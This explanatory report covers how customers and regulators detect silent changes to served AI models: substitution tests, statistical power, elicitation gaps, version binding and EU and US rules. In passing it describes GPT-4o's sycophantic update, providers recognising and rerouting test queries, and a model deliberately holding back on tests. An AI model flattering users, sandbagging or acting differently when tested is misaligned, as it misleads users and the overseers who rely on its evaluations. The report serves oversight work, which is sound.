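Fang and colleagues use obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. They ask the official model for candidate questions with numerical answers and keep those it answers the same way under different settings, even if the answer is wrong. They then repeat the questions to estimate how often the model's answers change, and take a cautious upper bound on that rate, p₀. If k of the relay's n answers differ from the stored ones, they calculate the probability of at least k differences at rate p₀ and flag the relay if that probability is below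 5%.

The method detected all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. It also made no errors under the changes of instructions and temperature that defeated Model Equality Testing. The same robustness may cause it to miss light fine-tuning, which could leave a model's recall of obscure facts unchanged. Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the relay had to divert between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before the method reached 95% power.

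Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 live relay endpoints on six platforms, and six of those seven claimed to serve Anthropic's Claude models. Seven platforms each sold the same two Claude models at two prices. For Claude Opus 4.6, the audit flagged five of the seven lower-priced versions and one of the higher-priced ones. This pattern fits deliberate substitution, but the audit can't establish the cause.

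Miao and colleagues use even simpler questions, such as asking the model to pick a random number or colour. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in such choices. The tester asks five questions 50 times each and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers to each question from the official API. For four models the researchers examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when the provider used either the claimed model or a different one for every request. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

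At a 10% share, the hundredfold rule would raise the number of requests from 250 to 25,000, at a cost of $0.30 to $4.80. The stored sample would also have to grow, because errors in the stored frequencies would otherwise hide such a small difference. This cost is still modest, but thousands of requests to pick a colour do not look like ordinary business traffic.

### Recognised test queries

If a provider recognises test queries, it can send them to the original model and all other queries to a different one. The share π of test queries sent to the different model is then zero, so a larger sample does not help. The change therefore does not meet the first of the five conditions for detection, which is that it must reach the test inputs.

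Testers can make it harder for a provider to recognise test queries by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and fresh questions for each audit. Zhu and colleagues use real users' prompts for this reason, but they have not tried their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Fang and colleagues do not claim that their method protects against a provider that recognises every question. In the log-probability paper, Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that treats test queries differently could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update.

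How much rerouting matters depends on the provider's motives. A relay that profits from substituting another model has a reason to hide the switch, but a vendor making a routine upgrade has little reason to disguise it from a customer's nightly test. The insurer therefore has less to fear from rerouting than from having saved no earlier replies for comparison.

Providers can also obstruct tests without targeting them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which prevented one-token tests there.

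### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the distribution of the API's replies has changed. A new model could cause this, but so could a different chip, rounding setting or hidden instruction. In one of the 37 suspected changes found by tracking log-probabilities, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens' text changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts between tokens and text. More sensitive tests detect more harmless changes, so a test that can register one step of fine-tuning will also react to updates that no user would notice.

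The tests do not show whether the model became more capable either. Most of them measure a distance between the old and new models that is the same in both directions, so an improvement and a deterioration can give identical results. The size of the distance is only a rough guide to how much the change matters. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that their statistic explained about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between two endpoints.

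An alarm is most useful to the insurer as a signal to repeat the expensive false-claim test, with a fraud investigator marking the results. The nightly comparison costs a few dollars a year and could reveal the vendor's switch the next morning, even if the vendor's version records didn't show it.

A night without an alarm is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the model behind the API. If the insurer's engineers give the assistant new data or a higher step limit, it may be able to do more. But the test prompts still go straight to the vendor's API, so P still equals Q and the test correctly detects no change. Sending the test prompts through the whole assistant would cover some of these changes, but then any routine edit to the assistant's instructions could also set off the alarm.

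## Measuring whether a change is a change in capability

The insurer learns from a statistical alarm that the vendor's model now answers differently, but not whether it can do more. To find out, the insurer has to test the new version on tasks and score the results. Suppose its testers wrote 200 short tasks before the launch, each covering one part of a false claim, such as producing an invoice that fits a given repair. The old assistant passed 100 (50%), and the new one passes 110 (55%) the morning after the alarm.

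The new version may be more capable. It may also be no more capable but respond better to the testers' prompts, or it may simply have been lucky. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system can do and what a test brings out, so:

change in score = change in capability − change in elicitation gap + chance

The insurer observes only the left-hand side.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

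*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then ran ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Some enthusiasts took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say so in general.

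Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". In most cases, neither version did the divisions. The March version listed the possible factors and then gave an answer.

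Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0% for the March version and 51.1% for the June version come from that revision. Always answering "composite" on a balanced set would score about the same as the June version. The March score may not reflect real skill either. The added numbers were a random sample of all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Answering "composite" for those endings and "prime" for all others would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which rules out this shortcut and may be why they found no skill in the March version.

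The June version put formatting marks around its code, which kept the testing site from running it. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the programming result reversed, with the pass rate rising from 52% in March to 70% in June. Both results are useful, because the update would have hurt a company whose software runs the code exactly as delivered but helped a programmer who copies out the code.

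A customer can no longer assume that an update under an old model name affects only style and willingness to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capability to stay the same because, they argued, a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which developers never repeat for a given model, and later fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. That reasoning has held up less well than their criticism of the test, since R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose severalfold during training that came after pre-training.

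Researchers have also become more careful about measuring how much an unchanged model varies. In an early check, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, whereas running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing an unchanged model with itself a null test. Kaplan also fine-tunes models on known amounts of harmful advice to find the smallest change the method can detect, and reports how large a change could remain hidden when the method detects none. The method measures disposition, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, but a test of capability needs the same checks.

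### Chance on 200 questions

The programming test had only 50 problems. If the two versions had answered separate sets of problems, the rise from 52% to 70% would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (1.96).

A standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions the testers could have asked. For a pass rate p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the insurer's 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for each version. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points.

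The insurer's 5-point rise is therefore about one standard error. If the model hadn't improved, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about a third of the time.

The insurer also needs to know how often its test would detect a real improvement. For an unpaired test, in which the versions answer separate sets of questions, the number each version must answer is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

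The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 55%, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 per group.

| True rise from 50% | Questions each version needs for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 10 points | 385 |
| 20 points | 90 |

With 200 questions, the insurer would have only a 17% chance of finding a significant change if the assistant had improved by 5 points. The assistant would have to improve by about 14 points for that chance to reach 80%.

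These figures assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. If the insurer's 200 tasks come from 20 invented accidents, the insurer has less evidence than 200 independent tasks would provide.

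Testing many abilities also makes a false alarm more likely. If the insurer checks 20 abilities, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

### Reusing the same questions

The insurer can learn much more from 200 tasks if both versions attempt the same ones. A task that both pass or both fail provides no evidence about which version is better, so McNemar's test counts only the tasks on which their results differ. If, out of n tasks, the new version passes b that the old one failed and fails c that the old one passed, the change in score is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n.

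The table shows three ways a score can rise from 100 to 110 out of 200. The p-value is the probability of a split between gains and losses at least this uneven if the two are equally likely.

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Standard error (points) | p-value | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 5.0 | 0.37 | 1,560 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.10 | 460 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 210 |

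Two versions with unrelated successes would typically produce the first row, and reusing the tasks doesn't help in that case. In the last row, the same 5-point rise is good evidence of a real difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) likewise treats a gain of 3.0 points as more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the systems behind the smaller gain disagreed less often.

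Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). At the median, the insurer would need about 730 tasks instead of 1,560. Successive versions of one model may agree more often than the models on a leaderboard do, which would reduce the number of tasks further.

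Asking each question several times helps too, because it averages out the luck in individual answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For models that score about 50%, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the luck in which questions the testers chose, so collecting more answers per question eventually stops helping.

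Setting the temperature to zero, as B3IT does, makes the answers vary less, but Miller advises against it for measuring ability. It can change the average score, and it may turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which makes the differences between questions larger.

The insurer has to prepare for this comparison before the switch. If it saved only one answer per task, it can't collect nine more once the vendor has withdrawn the old model. It should also keep the old answers as well as their marks, so that a fraud investigator can mark old and new answers together, in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. Kaplan points out that a marker's consistent biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the marker's blind spot. One such change is a forgery becoming too good for the marker to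 recognise.

Reused tasks can also leak into training data. A model trained on the insurer's tasks could score higher on them without being any better at new ones. The insurer can check for this by holding some tasks back and using them only when the score on the reused tasks rises.

### The elicitation gap

Even a statistically significant rise in score may come from a change in the elicitation gap. Suppose both versions could pass 70% of the tasks with the best possible prompts. With the testers' prompts, the old version passes 50% and the new one passes 65%. The score rises by 15 points while capability stays the same.

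A tester who used only AISI's smaller token budget, or only the standard scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, would have missed much of what the tested models could do.

Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR which found that, on some agent tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer model version. To estimate how several shortcomings combine, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a frontier model's published score on a set of software tasks and multiply together the fractions that remain with a weaker scaffold, no tools, less reasoning and so on. The result, about 12% of full capability, is only an illustration. Four of the fractions also involve a change of model, and the multiplication assumes that each shortcoming acts independently, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

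A survey of published research found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. When papers omit this setting, a reader comparing them cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more reasoning.

The reasoning setting can also hide a change within one model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested the same weights with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely shifted until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. This was a shift in disposition in one small model, but an insurer that tested in only one mode could miss a change in ability for the same reason.

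A fair comparison gives each version an equal chance to do well. Identical prompts favor the old model if testers spent weeks adjusting them to it. Testers can spend the same effort on prompts for the new model, but they should choose the best prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Otherwise luck will inflate the result. If ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 50% and their scores on 200 tasks vary independently, the highest score will average about 55%. That five-point difference matches the insurer's entire apparent gain.

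If the new assistant assembles a convincing false insurance claim, the old one might have been able to do so too with better prompts. The insurer can act without knowing whether it could, because an approval memo that rates the risk as low is now wrong either way. The answer still matters, because if the old version could do it, the testers' methods need fixing and other ratings in the memo may also be wrong.

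A model that deliberately holds back would widen the gap in a way that better prompts might not fix.

### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Further training can make a model succeed often at a task it rarely completed before. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask when this amounts to a new capability. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more likely, and creation if it adds new ones. Without the limits, almost any behaviour expressible in text would count as accessible, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.

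Their mathematics shows that a large rise in score can be pure elicitation. Suppose training rewards right answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the odds of a right answer change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(ΔR / β)

Here ΔR is the extra reward for a right answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, with ΔR = 1 and β = 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of success, initially 1 to 99, by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the success rate to 60%. The old model could already give every kind of answer that the new one gives. Asking the old model 300 times would have given a 95% chance of at least one success.

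When scores jump after an update, testers can give the old version several hundred attempts at the same tasks. If it succeeds, the update mainly made an existing ability more reliable. If it still fails, the new version may have gained an ability, though the old one might yet succeed with a longer search or a better prompt. Li and Liu, whose paper argues a position and does not report an experiment, accept that accessible support has no single agreed measure and changes with the budget.

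For oversight, the right number of attempts to test is the number users have. Suppose the insurer's customers can make ten attempts at a document. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with the old model and over 99.9% with the new one. Li and Liu would call this elicitation, since 300 attempts would have revealed the ability in the old model. But a customer limited to ten attempts can now do something that would probably have failed before, so the insurer should treat this as a change in what its system can do.

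### Changes that routine checks missed

Companies can miss large changes even in their own models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the results of the company's standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

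The standard tests did not measure sycophancy, so a larger sample would not have helped. The trial with users was even misleading, since people may approve of replies that flatter them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

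Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked at first like normal variation in performance. Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025), says that one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and that its impact grew from 29 August.

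Such a fault is hard to detect from average accuracy. If it lowered accuracy from 50% to 40% on the 16% of Sonnet 4 requests affected at the worst point, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points. An unpaired test would need about 15,300 questions from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

GPT-4o's update changed how the model treated its users, and Anthropic's bugs lowered the quality of some replies, so neither case was a capability gain. Both are still relevant because the companies had far better access to their models than a customer has, and because users noticed the effects. A hidden gain in ability might cause no complaints.

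Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. In the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Like the 2023 results, this shows that a served model can change substantially under one name, but not whether it became more or less capable.

### Tests that reach their ceiling

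A test can also become too easy to detect an improvement. Suppose the old assistant passes 198 of the 200 tasks. The new one can gain at most two, and chance alone would produce a result that lopsided half the time. For a paired test to reach significance at the 5% level, the new version has to gain at least six tasks, even if it loses none. If the old version failed fewer than six, no improvement can produce a significant result. If a test is too hard, both versions fail every task, even if one has come much closer to succeeding.

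In 2026, METR reached the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. Its time horizons measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, and it has few very long tasks. In May, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published three widely different values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

If a test has only five long tasks and a model completes four, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere between 28% and 99%. A somewhat better model might also complete four, or only three. A customer could not tell from such results whether an update had improved the model on long tasks, even if the updated model was clearly better on short tasks that older models had already mastered.

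Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that overseers should treat this kind of failure as information. Their warning signs include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between strong systems, and test gains that don't match results in real use. They propose that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone confirms that it still measures what it should. The essay does not estimate how quickly tests wear out, so it gives little guidance on when a framework should expire.

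Replacing a test also has a drawback that they do not discuss. The insurer gains statistical power by comparing successive versions on the same tasks, and it loses that comparison when it switches to harder ones. It can avoid a gap in the record by running the current model on both sets of tasks before retiring the old one, but it has to do this while the vendor still serves that version.

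## Version identity, disclosure and the duty to re-evaluate

The insurer would have needed no test to learn of the switch if the vendor had told it. A notice is the simplest way for a governance layer to find out about a change, and it works even for changes too small for any test to detect. But a customer can rely on being told only under three conditions:

1. The customer can request a fixed snapshot, one version of the model that never changes.
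2. The published evaluation names that snapshot, and not just the product family.
3. Someone outside the vendor can check that the version now answering requests is the one the evaluators tested. This link is called binding.

The insurer failed to meet the first condition because it requested the model by an alias, a name that the vendor can move from one version to the next. If it had requested a snapshot, which is a fixed version, it would have kept the old model until the vendor retired it and could have run both versions on the same tasks before switching. Even with a snapshot, the insurer would have to rely on the vendor's promise not to change it. That promise usually covers only the weights, so the vendor may still change the safety filter or the hidden instructions.

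### The Silent Updates Scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far AI companies meet these conditions. It calls an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. A change to a safety filter, or to the rule that determines which model handles a request, can count even when the weights stay the same.

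They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The questions cover version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They gave seven hosts that serve other companies' models a separate score out of four.

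A single rater did all the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where documents had changed, the researchers used archived copies from up to a year earlier. They searched for a counterexample before accepting that every company scored zero on a question.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The average reveals little about binding, because a company can also earn points by, for example, giving longer notice before it retires a model. The individual answers are more useful:

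| Property | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| Evaluation that names a snapshot customers can request | 1 of 9, in part |
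| Usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| Public way to link an API reply to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, so a lack of evaluation does not explain the zeros. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify whether its results describe that snapshot.

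Anthropic came closest. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that evaluators tested the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by a fixed name. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some dangerous-capability results are the highest score from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't describe the product customers receive.

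An API reply usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way at any of the nine companies to check that the weights, instructions and filters behind the name match the tested ones.

A second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The paper also gives two different counts, four and three, of the companies that document behaviour changes in existing versions. The zeros are probably more reliable than the totals, because a single counterexample would have overturned any zero. The zeros reflect only public disclosure, so a company could keep a perfect internal record and still score zero. Meta's low score is harder to interpret because its API was partly closed to outsiders during the study.

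*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025), a broader survey, also found little openness about models after release. Major developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added new questions and companies, which may account for some of the fall.

### One name, ten releases

A provider can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes record ten releases under that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months.

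Because DeepSeek documented these releases, they are not silent updates under Abraham and Bucknall's definition. A customer who read the release notes could have repeated its tests each time. But an auditor who only compared the model name in an approval memo with the one in the configuration would have found a match after all ten releases.

The same model name can also refer to different things at different companies. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing their precision. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with an added content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. An evaluation done through one of these services may therefore not apply to the others.

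Customers who want to run the outside tests described earlier may face contractual limits. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit certain competitive uses, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that these clauses could also cover benchmarking. Applying them to the insurer would be a broad reading, since it only compares replies each night and doesn't compete with any of these companies. Rival developers have more reason for concern. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

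### Content hashes

A hash can identify a model's files as well as an agent's definition. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest form of binding in their sample, because an evaluator who records the hash can later request exactly the same version. Replicate's example also shows that this is practical for commercial services, and computing a hash takes almost no compute compared with running a model.

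However, a hash identifies a file, not the source of a reply. Someone who has the file can recompute the hash, but a customer who receives only replies has to trust the host to run that file. Hashes therefore protect customers from accidental switches by an honest host, but not from deliberate substitution.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

With attestation, the customer relies on the maker of the processor instead of relying only on the vendor's word. In outline, it works as follows:

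1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. That software then hashes the model's weights.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the server returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old report.
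4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those the evaluator recorded.
5. The customer encrypts its requests so that only the attested software can read them, which stops the vendor from passing them straight to another machine.

A valid report is evidence that a genuine processor loaded particular software and weights. It can also cover the safety filter and hidden instructions if the vendor includes them in the hashes. The report does not show that the software does what the vendor claims, so someone still has to inspect the code, particularly to check that it doesn't forward requests to a different model.

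Nvidia has offered the feature on its data-centre processors since the H100, and in published benchmarks it slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Apple already uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of its AI features. It publishes a log of the server software, and a customer's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in that log. None of the nine companies in the scorecard offered customers a documented equivalent that linked its API to an evaluation.

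Attestation is weakest against someone with physical access to the server, which the vendor or its cloud supplier has. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from current server processors by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to the memory. Anyone with an attestation key can sign false reports. A vendor making a routine upgrade has little reason to forge them, so attestation would still have exposed the switch at the insurer.

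### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Mathematics can replace trust in the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment c, a short code that fixes the weights w without revealing them. When the model returns reply y to input x, the vendor also sends a proof of this statement:

there are weights w such that Commit(w) = c and f(w, x) = y

Here f is the model's computation. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a vendor that used other weights could not feasibly produce a valid one. If the software picks tokens at random, the statement also has to fix the random numbers, or the vendor could choose numbers that produce the reply it wants.

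The proof covers one reply, and it covers the filter and hidden instructions only if the statement includes them. It links the reply to an evaluation only if the evaluators confirmed that they tested the weights behind c.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce proofs. A 2024 research system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Many commercial models are much larger, and for them the method remains mostly a research tool.

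Random checks would reduce the computation needed. The vendor could record a commitment to every reply, and the insurer could later pick 300 replies at random and ask for proofs. If another model wrote 1% of the replies, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. At 15 minutes each, the 300 proofs would take 75 hours to compute. A vendor could manage that for an occasional audit, but not for every customer every night.

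Whichever method a vendor uses, binding identifies the model that is running but doesn't measure its abilities. A change in rounding produces a new hash even if the model's abilities stay the same, and a better scaffold at the insurer leaves the hash unchanged. A notice or a failed check therefore has to lead to a new evaluation, and the law and company policies determine when a developer must run one.

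### When a changed model counts as new in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so it matters when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it, including distillation and quantisation.

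If the two versions at the insurer came from the same pre-training run, the vendor has therefore not released a new model in the legal sense. It must still keep its technical documentation current throughout the model's life. If the model is one of the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the vendor must also continuously assess and reduce that risk.

When another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for others.

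This test can miss large gains. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training that raised R1-Zero's mathematics score severalfold took well under a third as much compute as pre-training. An outside company doing that training would have stayed below the threshold. Bigger inference budgets, new tools and better scaffolds need no training, so they never count towards the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

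In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explore an alternative based on behaviour. They suggest comparing the two versions' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Where that would take too many resources, they would predict the difference from the type and amount of fine-tuning, once experiments had established how fine-tuning relates to that difference. They set no threshold, which they consider a matter of law and policy, and argue that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one.

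The Act has a separate test for high-risk AI systems, which it classifies by how an organisation uses AI. Pacchiardi and colleagues quote its definition of a "substantial modification": a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Because the test applies to the whole system, it can cover new tools and scaffolds as well as new weights. But a provider that rents its model can apply the test only if it knows the model has been switched. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing for life and health insurance but not routine claims handling.

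### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules on re-evaluation are in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code must give the AI Office a report explaining why the systemic risks of its model are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

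The chapter's examples of such grounds include further post-training, access to more tools and more inference compute, so it explicitly covers several gains that the one-third test misses. It also lists material changes in how customers use the model or build it into other systems, serious incidents, and developments that make earlier evaluations less valid. A better scaffold published by a third party could count as such a development.

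When a company deliberately changes a model it sells, it must complete the new risk assessment before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines itself, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or inference compute.

Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. To use this exception, a company has to know that no capability has changed, and it could easily be wrong if it relied on the same tests as before.

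These rules would do little to help the insurer directly. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall within its scope. The four systemic risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so an improvement at forging invoices would probably not require an update. The full report also goes to the AI Office, and the company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns of a wider trend towards private disclosure.

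The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models must give businesses that build systems on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, and keep it current. The Commission has had the power to enforce this with fines since 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The listed contents include intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, but not an alert when an alias moves to another snapshot, so the insurer would need to ask for one in its contract.

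### US state laws and company frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. A developer could count a tenfold increase in inference budget as substantial, but the law does not require it to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

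Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set two numerical triggers for a comprehensive assessment. It required one when a model reached four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last model assessed. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and improvements in elicitation, using calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure those improvements. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced these triggers with regular risk reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months.

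Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as new features that make the earlier safety reports no longer apply.

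| Rule | What reopens the assessment | Larger inference budgets, new tools and better scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for changes by another company | Significant change, normally judged by training compute above a third of the original | Missed by the compute test |
| EU high-risk rules | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Covered, if the provider of the system learns of them |
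| EU Code of Practice | Material change to the case for accepting the risk | Tools and inference named as examples; scaffolds covered less directly |
| California's law | New or substantially modified frontier model | Depends on the developer's definition |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Partly covered, by the six-month trigger |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance in a later version | Unclear if the model itself stays the same |
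| OpenAI, April 2025 | Unexpectedly large gain, or significant change in deployment | Covered, if OpenAI makes the change and considers it significant |

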